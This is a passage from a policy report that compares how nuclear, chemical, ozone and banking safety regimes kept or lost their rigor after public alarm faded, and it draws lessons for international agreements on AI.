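The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November 2024 that the old hotline was not in use, as Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in *Kremlin says freezing Ukraine war along current frontlines would be unacceptable* (2024). He said this a day after Russia lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons, so he may have meant it partly as a warning. The Russian state news agency TASS quoted him as saying that the presidents had a newer protected link with video but had not used it lately. By September 2026 Trump and Putin were talking by phone for about an hour, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin assured Trump that Russia is not planning to attack Europe* (2026). The presidents' willingness to talk had changed, while the equipment had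 been available throughout.

Military contacts have stopped and started in the same way. *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the two governments suspended high-level military dialogue in 2021, the year they extended New START, and agreed to restore it around the day the treaty expired. In between, they opened a hotline to avoid clashes over Ukraine. Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reports that, apart from tests, the two militaries used it once in the war's first nine months. There may have been few dangerous encounters, or commanders may not have thought a call would help.

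The Incidents at Sea Agreement is still in place, and the U.S. and Russian navies held their yearly consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There is little public evidence that they have met since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the agreement may now be mostly a formality.

A party can also refuse to answer a call. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new US-China channel for AI incidents will be cheap to maintain, which makes it more likely to last but doesn't guarantee that either government will answer.

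### When rivals share safety technology

Rivals sometimes go further and help each other make dangerous technology safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when US attempts to do this with the Soviet Union, Russia and China succeeded and when they failed. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's 2024 study, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Rivals can share simpler ideas with little trust, but they need a great deal to share a complex safety system, because that takes close technical cooperation in which each side risks revealing secrets about its own weapons.

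In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the general idea behind permissive action links, the coded locks that stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without authority, partly so that the Soviets would adopt them. This was a simple case, because officials could explain the idea without showing anyone an American warhead. Guarding and accounting for nuclear material in the 1990s was more complicated, and American and Russian weapons scientists spent years visiting each other's laboratories to work on it. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories broke down in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs.

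These cases are few, and trust is hard to separate from the general state of relations between the governments. Russia also needed the money in the 1990s. Cooperation may build trust as well as depend on it, so it may be difficult to say which came first. Still, the argument helps explain why a shared fear is not enough. Two governments may both fear an accident yet refuse to exchange the details that would prevent one. In AI, a laboratory can publish the outline of a safety test at little risk, but working through a rival's results on a dangerous capability could reveal how advanced the rival's models are.

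In 2016 China and the United States opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reports that competition between the two countries has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the center in July 2026.

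## Nuclear plant safety after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Civilian nuclear power is a simpler case of a shared hazard than nuclear weapons, because hardly anyone gains from an accident at another country's reactor. Public alarm about it has also risen and faded several times since the 1970s, so there is a long record of which safety arrangements lasted and some evidence of whether they stayed strict.

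On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A similar valve had stuck in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there caught the problem in time, but nobody passed a warning to the crew in Pennsylvania.

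After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Two months later, in December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Other governments reviewed their own rules, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, revised its voluntary safety codes and began sending review teams to plants on request.

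A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had announced anything. By late September the IAEA's members had adopted two binding conventions. One requires governments to warn others about accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

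In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. It is the only accident besides Chernobyl with the top rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. This time governments agreed only on a voluntary IAEA action plan.

### Why only Chernobyl led to treaties

Five conditions seem to help a warning shot produce an international agreement. The table compares the three accidents on each.

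| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | Almost none | Fallout over much of Europe | Slight |
| Political alignment | Little demand for a treaty | Strong, including in Moscow | Major nuclear powers resisted new duties |
| A ready solution | Mostly domestic reforms | IAEA guidelines on warning and aid | Mostly domestic reforms |

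Harm across borders explains the different outcomes better than the first two conditions do, since all three accidents met those. Three Mile Island exposed faults in training and regulation that Americans could correct themselves. Chernobyl showed that no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbors, and no country could fix that alone.

The politics were also unusually favorable in 1986. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised more openness, and his government was embarrassed by its silence about Chernobyl. In May he called for an international warning system. Negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines on accident warnings and mutual aid that the IAEA had published in the two years before the accident. Countries from both Cold War blocs already belonged to the agency, and Chatham House credits it with providing a place to negotiate. An existing institution may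 therefore be necessary for a quick agreement, but not sufficient.

The response to COVID-19 supports the same conclusion. The World Health Organization already existed, and the harm crossed every border, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out. Still, the five conditions come from looking back at a few famous crises, so they are bound to fit those crises fairly well. The conditions also overlap. For example, fallout on a country's farms helps create the political will for a treaty.

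Fukushima looked like a national failure. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) names the breakdown of Japan's regulatory system as one of the main causes of the accident. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012. The country had largely ignored a 2008 IAEA review that found its inspections inadequate, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Even five years after the accident, Japanese inspectors spent 168 hours a year at each plant, compared with an average of 2,000 in the United States.

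Some governments did want a binding response. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety upgrades at older plants. That treaty relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties settled for a nonbinding declaration. The Chernobyl conventions had required much less. They cover what governments do after an accident and don't prohibit running a dangerous reactor. Russia still operates several reactors of the Chernobyl type.

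Both conventions remain in force, but how firmly the duty to warn binds governments is less clear. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied that the complex was the source. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, and the convention that requires warnings covers only releases that could matter for another country's safety. Russia may therefore have complied with the treaty's terms without warning its neighbors.

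### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO places much heavier demands on its members than the conventions place on governments. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it closely in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, owned by 26 utilities. It had about 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year. Each utility contributed according to how many reactors it owned. INPO could match the industry's salaries, which government regulators often can't.

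INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and tested operators on a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

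The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem. INPO followed up most closely on the weakest plants and arranged for other utilities to help them. It also sent useful lessons to the whole industry with the plant's name removed, a kind of warning Three Mile Island never received.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

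Poor grades also cost utilities money. They insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that could see the grades and charged lower premiums for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source. None had ever tried, and the commission thought the insurer would soon have considered dropping a utility that did.

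INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it met with the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants. The most famous case was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems from 1984 onward, including employees asleep on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

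### Why competitors' accidents mattered

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the American political scientist Joseph Rees argued that utilities accepted all this because an accident at any one plant could ruin them all by turning the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. Before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself," a phrase of his that the oil spill commission quotes. Afterward, even the owner of an excellent plant had reason to worry about safety at the worst one.

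Federal law also makes reactor owners depend on each other financially. If an accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit of well over $100 million per reactor.

Even though the companies depend on one another, a utility might prefer to save money on its own plant while the others pay for safety. INPO's inspections and the closed meeting discourage this by showing all the chief executives which companies are falling behind. James Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, lists the involvement of chief executives first among the things that make it effective.

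The hostage argument also explains how INPO outlasted public alarm. Even when the public was calm, utilities had a reason to support INPO as long as they expected the next accident to frighten people again. They had billions of dollars invested in plants that would run for decades, so they had a reason to keep thinking about an accident after others had stopped. So did the insurer, which would have to pay for damage to the plants whatever the public mood. This makes the penalty for leaving INPO more dependable than one that another government has to remember to impose.

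But companies that would all suffer from bad publicity also share an interest in keeping problems quiet. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders can't easily check either concern.

By 2011 American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission credited INPO with part of the decline. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the NRC had also tightened its rules after 1979, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

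The model may also be hard to copy. According to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, an announcement of a talk by Ellis at Stanford University, the utilities gave INPO significant authority over operations and training. That was easier for utilities, which mostly served separate territories and used similar reactors, than it would be for oil companies, or for AI companies that compete for the same customers. But INPO survived after many states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s, so competition doesn't necessarily end this kind of cooperation.

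### WANO

Chernobyl showed that operators' futures also depended on the safety of plants abroad. In 1989 utilities from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted INPO's peer inspections and its sharing of data and lessons. Nearly every operator of a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to it. Fukushima reminded them again that an accident abroad could put them out of business. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the accident and its last three in 2023, although no German plant had failed.

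WANO has much less power over its members than INPO has over its own. It deals with dozens of national regulators, some of them weak, and has no single one to call on when a plant ignores its advice. It also lacks a common insurer that could raise a careless member's premiums. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a WANO member but still put off acting on its own engineers' warning about a very large tsunami.

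After Fukushima, WANO became stricter. It began inspecting plants every four years, with a follow-up visit after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. Before the accident, inspections had often been about six years apart. It also paid more attention to emergency planning and to whether operators understood their plants' designs. By 2018 members had to accept an inspection every four years, Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports, though an equally thorough one by another organization could count.

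According to WANO's *Peer Review – a potent catalyst for change*, its inspectors found in 2015 that staff at Japan's Ohi plant had become worse at managing safety during shutdowns. Managers had put too much of their effort into changes required by the post-Fukushima safety rules, and they made changes after the inspection. This is WANO's own account of a success, and WANO doesn't publish the reports that would show how often its inspectors miss problems.

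### Did the rigor last?

Other industry bodies created after disasters have continued to exist without keeping up their work. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, oil companies set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation and promised to pay for better cleanup technology. The oil spill commission found that "those commitments were soon forgotten as memories dimmed." The corporation still existed when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, but it was underfunded and had failed to innovate.

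INPO kept inspecting plants, but its grades can't show whether the inspections stayed equally strict. If most plants get a 1 or a 2, the plants may have improved or the inspectors may have become more lenient. Both INPO and the NRC missed at least one serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was still holding in the cooling water. The corrosion had probably been under way for years, and the NRC had let the owner delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks.

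The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a critical history, argues that federal enforcement grew stronger after 1979 and weakened from the 1990s, when a Republican Congress targeted it. On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cited 25 years of safe operation under the existing system, new technology, a law and an executive order. One commissioner supported the changes but warned in a published vote that "the devil will be in the details." Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will also take over the security drills the NRC now leads, while the agency observes.

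Fewer inspections may be reasonable because the plants' performance has improved. But this argument is also a clear example of successful prevention weakening support for further prevention, and with fewer inspections the NRC may be slower to notice a decline in performance. The NRC is also under political pressure. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* summarizes a meeting where former commissioners and senior staff discussed the removal of a commissioner, the loss of many employees, and an administration official's instruction to "rubber-stamp" certain reactor designs.

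It is too early to know how this will affect INPO. Its members and their insurer still have good reasons to fear an accident. But a plant's managers may take INPO's criticism less seriously if they doubt that the regulator will act on it.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker penalties. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

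Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. They set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that fell short but had not done so by the late 1990s.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation works without the threat of punishment. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, filed with the government between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, and counted plants that released more as relatively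 dirty. Each firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by production.

Large, well-known firms and relatively dirty ones were more likely to belong to the program. In the main analysis, members cleaned up their plants more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. They found no sign that it helped its members reduce emissions.

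The industry's overall emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Nonmembers began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outside pressure toward nonmembers. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Their models explained little of the variation in how fast firms improved.

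The evidence on accidents is more favorable. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that the program prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. But a similar comparison found that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. One possible reason is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

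King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with INPO, its nuclear counterpart. INPO had fewer members, less competition among them, and a powerful regulator in the background, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

From 2005, the chemical association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Other companies and local residents had previously checked members' programs informally, and Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reports that skeptics doubted how rigorous those checks were. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using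 data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no measurable effect on emissions on average. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covered 1,460 plants, found no statistically significant effect on accidents, but serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

Responsible Care still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* presents it as the industry's leading safety program worldwide. It has lasted almost as long as INPO, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed what its members did. Certification added the outside inspector that critics had asked for, but the auditor confirms that a company has a management system, while an INPO team spends two weeks watching a plant run. Competitors and the insurer also learn of a poor INPO grade, and a regulator that can close the plant learns of serious problems.

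## The ozone treaty and bank capital rules after the alarm passed

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has kept working for decades after most people stopped worrying about ozone. The bank capital rules that governments agreed after the 2007–08 financial crisis have a more mixed record. The international bodies that write and monitor them are still active, but several large economies have delayed or weakened some of the rules.

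### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and don't burn. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability lets CFCs drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

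Alarm about ozone had faded once before there was a treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Newer models then predicted smaller ozone losses, the Reagan administration took office opposed to new regulation, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

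Two months later, British scientists reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. This "ozone hole" made the issue urgent again, although scientists still disagreed about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The strongest evidence linking the hole to chlorine came out just afterward. The protocol's first limits were modest, requiring rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs in a little over a decade.

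### Why countries complied

The ozone treaty made its limits easy to tighten. The parties can approve faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers with a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The decision binds every party after six months, without ratification by parliaments. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They acted while people were still frightened, and the new deadlines stayed in force when the fear faded. A government that wanted weaker limits would have needed most of the others to agree.

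Countries also had a reason to join. The treaty bans trade in CFCs with countries that have not joined and restricts trade with them in products that contain CFCs. A country outside the treaty could keep making CFCs, but it would have fewer customers as more countries joined. A member can withdraw with a year's notice, but it then faces the same restrictions, which discourages leaving.

Poorer countries got extra time to switch to other chemicals and, from 1990, a fund to pay the added cost. China and India had objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, and they joined after governments agreed to create the fund. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Panels of scientists, economists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, so governments regularly hear about the danger even when press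 coverage has faded. Many of the engineers come from industry and know which substitutes work.

The producers' interests changed as well. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were best placed to make the substitutes, which cost more and could earn higher profits. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. Once a company had built factories for substitutes, it wanted the ban on CFCs to last.

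Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows how much the substitutes mattered. Rich countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions where users had no practical alternative. American strawberry growers said they had none, and the United States kept getting exemptions for them until 2016. The same treaty institutions oversaw this phase-out, but progress was slower because switching brought those growers only costs.

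By 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Every country has joined the treaty. In 2022 the treaty's panels expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency.

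### An illegal source of CFCs

In 2018, scientists led by a NOAA researcher reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had required every country to stop making it by 2010. The increase was about 13,000 metric tons a year. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of it to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheap.

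China's government stepped up inspections and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. Other governments pressed China to act but did not need to impose trade sanctions. The episode did little lasting damage because it was short. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that continued emissions of 67,000 metric tons a year would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery over Antarctica by well over a decade.

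The ozone treaty had not removed every incentive to cheat. Big chemical companies profited from the substitutes, but small foam makers could still save money by using CFC-11. Scientists found the source because monitoring stations happened to be nearby. Similar cheating would be much harder to trace in the large parts of the world that have no stations.

### New tasks and less money

The most common substitutes for CFCs, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs too. Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), rich countries have to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. The amendment could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

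By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The treaty's fund, expert panels and reporting rules are a good example of what Wallander called general assets, because the parties built them for one danger and used them to deal with another. American chemical companies again supported the new limits, partly because they had newer substitutes to sell. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

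But support for the treaty is weakening in less visible ways. Its technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half the new sum is money left over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat calls the total adequate, but it is a little over half of the panel's lower estimate.

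At the same meeting, the parties failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. Like the cuts to American reactor inspections, this loss could mean that new problems are found later.

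Some old assumptions have also turned out to be wrong. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments had assumed that only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), but far more is escaping. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Closing this exemption may be harder than ending the use of CFCs in refrigerators, because companies that use these chemicals have no profitable substitute.

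The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to how well the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes this to unusual weather and says that recovery is still on track. Officials who judged the danger by the latest hole could become complacent one year and alarmed the next without good reason.

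### How the financial crisis changed bank rules

In 2007 and 2008, losses on risky American mortgages spread through banks that had lent to one another and had little money of their own to absorb the losses. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, which gave them similar reasons to cooperate. They add that governments could act quickly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a group of large economies, already existed. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

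In April 2009 the G20 replaced a looser group, the Financial Stability Forum, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB watches for dangers to the financial system, reviews whether its members have carried out agreed reforms and publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure could do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, wrote the new capital rules, known as Basel III, and published them in 2010. Both bodies have their secretariats at the Bank for International Settlements, which was originally set up to handle German reparations.

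A bank's capital is, roughly, what its owners have put in or left in the business. If loans go bad, the owners lose this money before depositors lose any. Basel III compares the best kind of capital, common equity, with the bank's assets after weighting them by risk, so that a risky business loan counts for more than a government bond:

common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 7 percent.

The 7 percent consists of a minimum of 4.5 percent and a buffer of 2.5 percent. Before the crisis the minimum was in effect only 2 percent. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. Banks on the FSB's list have to hold between 1 and 3.5 percentage points more, depending on a score for size, complexity and links with other banks. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the surcharge applies automatically once a bank's score passes a threshold, so regulators don't need a new scare to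 impose it.

Basel III also requires banks to hold capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposures, whatever their risk. This leverage ratio guards against risk weights that turn out to be wrong. Other rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

The last part of Basel III, which the committee finished in 2017, limits how far large banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Suppose the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, but its own model gives $60 billion. If the bank must hold capital equal to 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets, it would need $7 billion under the formula and $4.2 billion under its model. Under the new rule, the model's figure can't be lower than 72.5 percent of the formula's, so the bank would need about $5.1 billion.

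The Basel capital rules are not treaty law, and the Basel Committee's charter says its decisions have no legal force. Members promise only to put the standards into their own laws. The committee checks whether they do and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the European Union's version "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the EU faced no penalty. A country can weaken its bank capital rules without other countries' votes, which it would need under the Montreal Protocol.

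### Delays and cuts

The first part of Basel III is in force in all the major financial centers. Members agreed to start applying the last part in January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all missed the new date.

| Where | When | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2018 | Congress freed many mid-sized banks from stricter rules | Threshold for automatic coverage rose from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets |
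| United States | 2023–2024 | Regulators proposed the last part of Basel III, then the Federal Reserve outlined a softer version | Planned increase for the eight largest banks fell from about 19 percent to 9 percent |
| United States | November 2025 | Regulators lowered the leverage requirement for the same eight | Less than 2 percent less capital for the parent companies, about 27 percent less for their main banks |
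| United States | March 2026 | Regulators proposed a new version, along with lower surcharges | A cut of about 5 percent for the largest banks |
| European Union | 2024–2025 | The EU twice postponed the rules on banks' trading | From January 2025 to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2023–2025 | Regulators postponed the last part three times | From January 2025 to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | December 2025 | The Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the whole banking system | From 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets |

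The EU began applying most of the last part in January 2025, after softening the rules. Its banking authority had estimated that adopting the rules unchanged would raise banks' capital requirements by about 18.5 percent. The European Commission expected its own version to raise them by 6.4 to 8.4 percent by 2030. British regulators likewise reduced the expected increase for major banks from about 3 percent to less than 1 percent.

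These changes are smaller than the increases that followed the crisis. The largest American banks still have more than twice as much common equity, relative to their risk-weighted assets, as they had in 2009. Shareholders can also take out less than the big cut for the banks' subsidiaries suggests, because the parent companies have to keep most of that capital. But American regulators have clearly changed direction. In 2023 they wanted the largest banks to hold a lot more capital, and by 2026 they wanted them to hold slightly less.

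### Is fading memory to blame?

The timing of the 2018 law fits the idea that governments forget. Congress passed it ten years after the crisis, with votes from both parties, when few banks were failing. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, was among the banks that benefited. It failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also said that looser rules and a less assertive approach after 2018 had weakened supervision.

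That failure revived the alarm, but not for long. Four months later regulators proposed the 19 percent increase, and 14 months after that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, said he would support less than half of it. Switzerland, by contrast, moved toward stricter rules after one of its two largest banks, Credit Suisse, collapsed in the same month as Silicon Valley Bank. It applied the last part of Basel III on January 1, 2025, and that June its government proposed rules that could require UBS, the other of the two, to hold about $26 billion more capital. The fresh memory of a near-disaster probably helped, but Switzerland also had a special reason to worry because UBS is enormous compared with the Swiss economy.

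Bank lobbying is another explanation. American banks fought the 2023 proposal with television advertisements and threats to sue, and argued that it would make loans more expensive. But banks had also lobbied hard in 2010, when they lost many of the main arguments, so lobbying alone doesn't explain the change. Lobbyists probably have more success when voters and politicians are no longer angry at banks. If so, fading memory made the lobbying more effective, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

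Rivalry between financial centers is the best-documented cause of the delays in Europe. When British regulators postponed their rules in January 2025, they said they wanted to know what the United States would do. The EU gave the same reason for postponing its trading rules, and Canada stopped phasing in its limit on banks' models to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. Each government could still remember the crisis and believe that strict rules made banks safer, but fear losing business to New York if it applied them alone. This is close to the two-state model, in which the least worried party decides the outcome.

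Some of the rules also had flaws. The leverage ratio requires as much capital for a US government bond as for a risky loan, so it can discourage banks from trading government bonds when markets most need buyers. Regulators temporarily relaxed the rule when the market for US government bonds seized up in March 2020. Critics of the 2023 proposal included housing and civil rights groups, who feared it would make mortgages harder to get for buyers with small down payments. Barr accepted some of these criticisms when he softened the proposal.

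Regulators could have fixed these flaws without reducing the total capital required, by raising other requirements to make up the difference. The Bank of England did defend a lower total, saying that banks had become less risky since it set its benchmark in 2015. That may be right, but banks may also look less risky because the rules have worked, and the year-2000 repairs raised the same difficulty. In the United States, a change of government also mattered, because the officials who proposed the cuts of 2025 and 2026 worked for an administration that wanted less regulation in general. Fading memory seems to have made these changes easier, but there is more direct evidence that rivalry and politics contributed.

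### What compliance was worth

The main difference between the two regimes is what members gained by complying. Once a company had replaced its CFC equipment, it had little reason to go back, since the old factories were gone and the new products were selling. A country that left the treaty would have lost trade for almost no benefit. Bank capital rules, by contrast, keep constraining banks. Every year, a bank's managers can see how much more they could lend or pay to shareholders if the requirement were a little lower, and their government hears that banks abroad face looser rules.

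The FSB meets the first two of the three grades of survival, since it still exists and still works. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as key to financial monitoring and coordination almost 20 years after the crisis. But it had no way to make the United States apply the last part of Basel III, and other governments became less willing to go ahead without the Americans.

An agreement to hold back powerful AI models would probably be more like the bank rules, because companies would give up income every year and no safer product could easily make up the loss. The ozone treaty is a more hopeful comparison in one respect, because a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, as a few once made CFCs. Governments that controlled the supply could limit sales to countries outside the agreement, which would give countries a reason to join even if they weren't very worried about AI. This would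 work only if the countries that make the chips were willing to keep to the agreement themselves, and the United States, where companies design most of the chips, would have to accept limits on its own AI industry.

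## AI summits and safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

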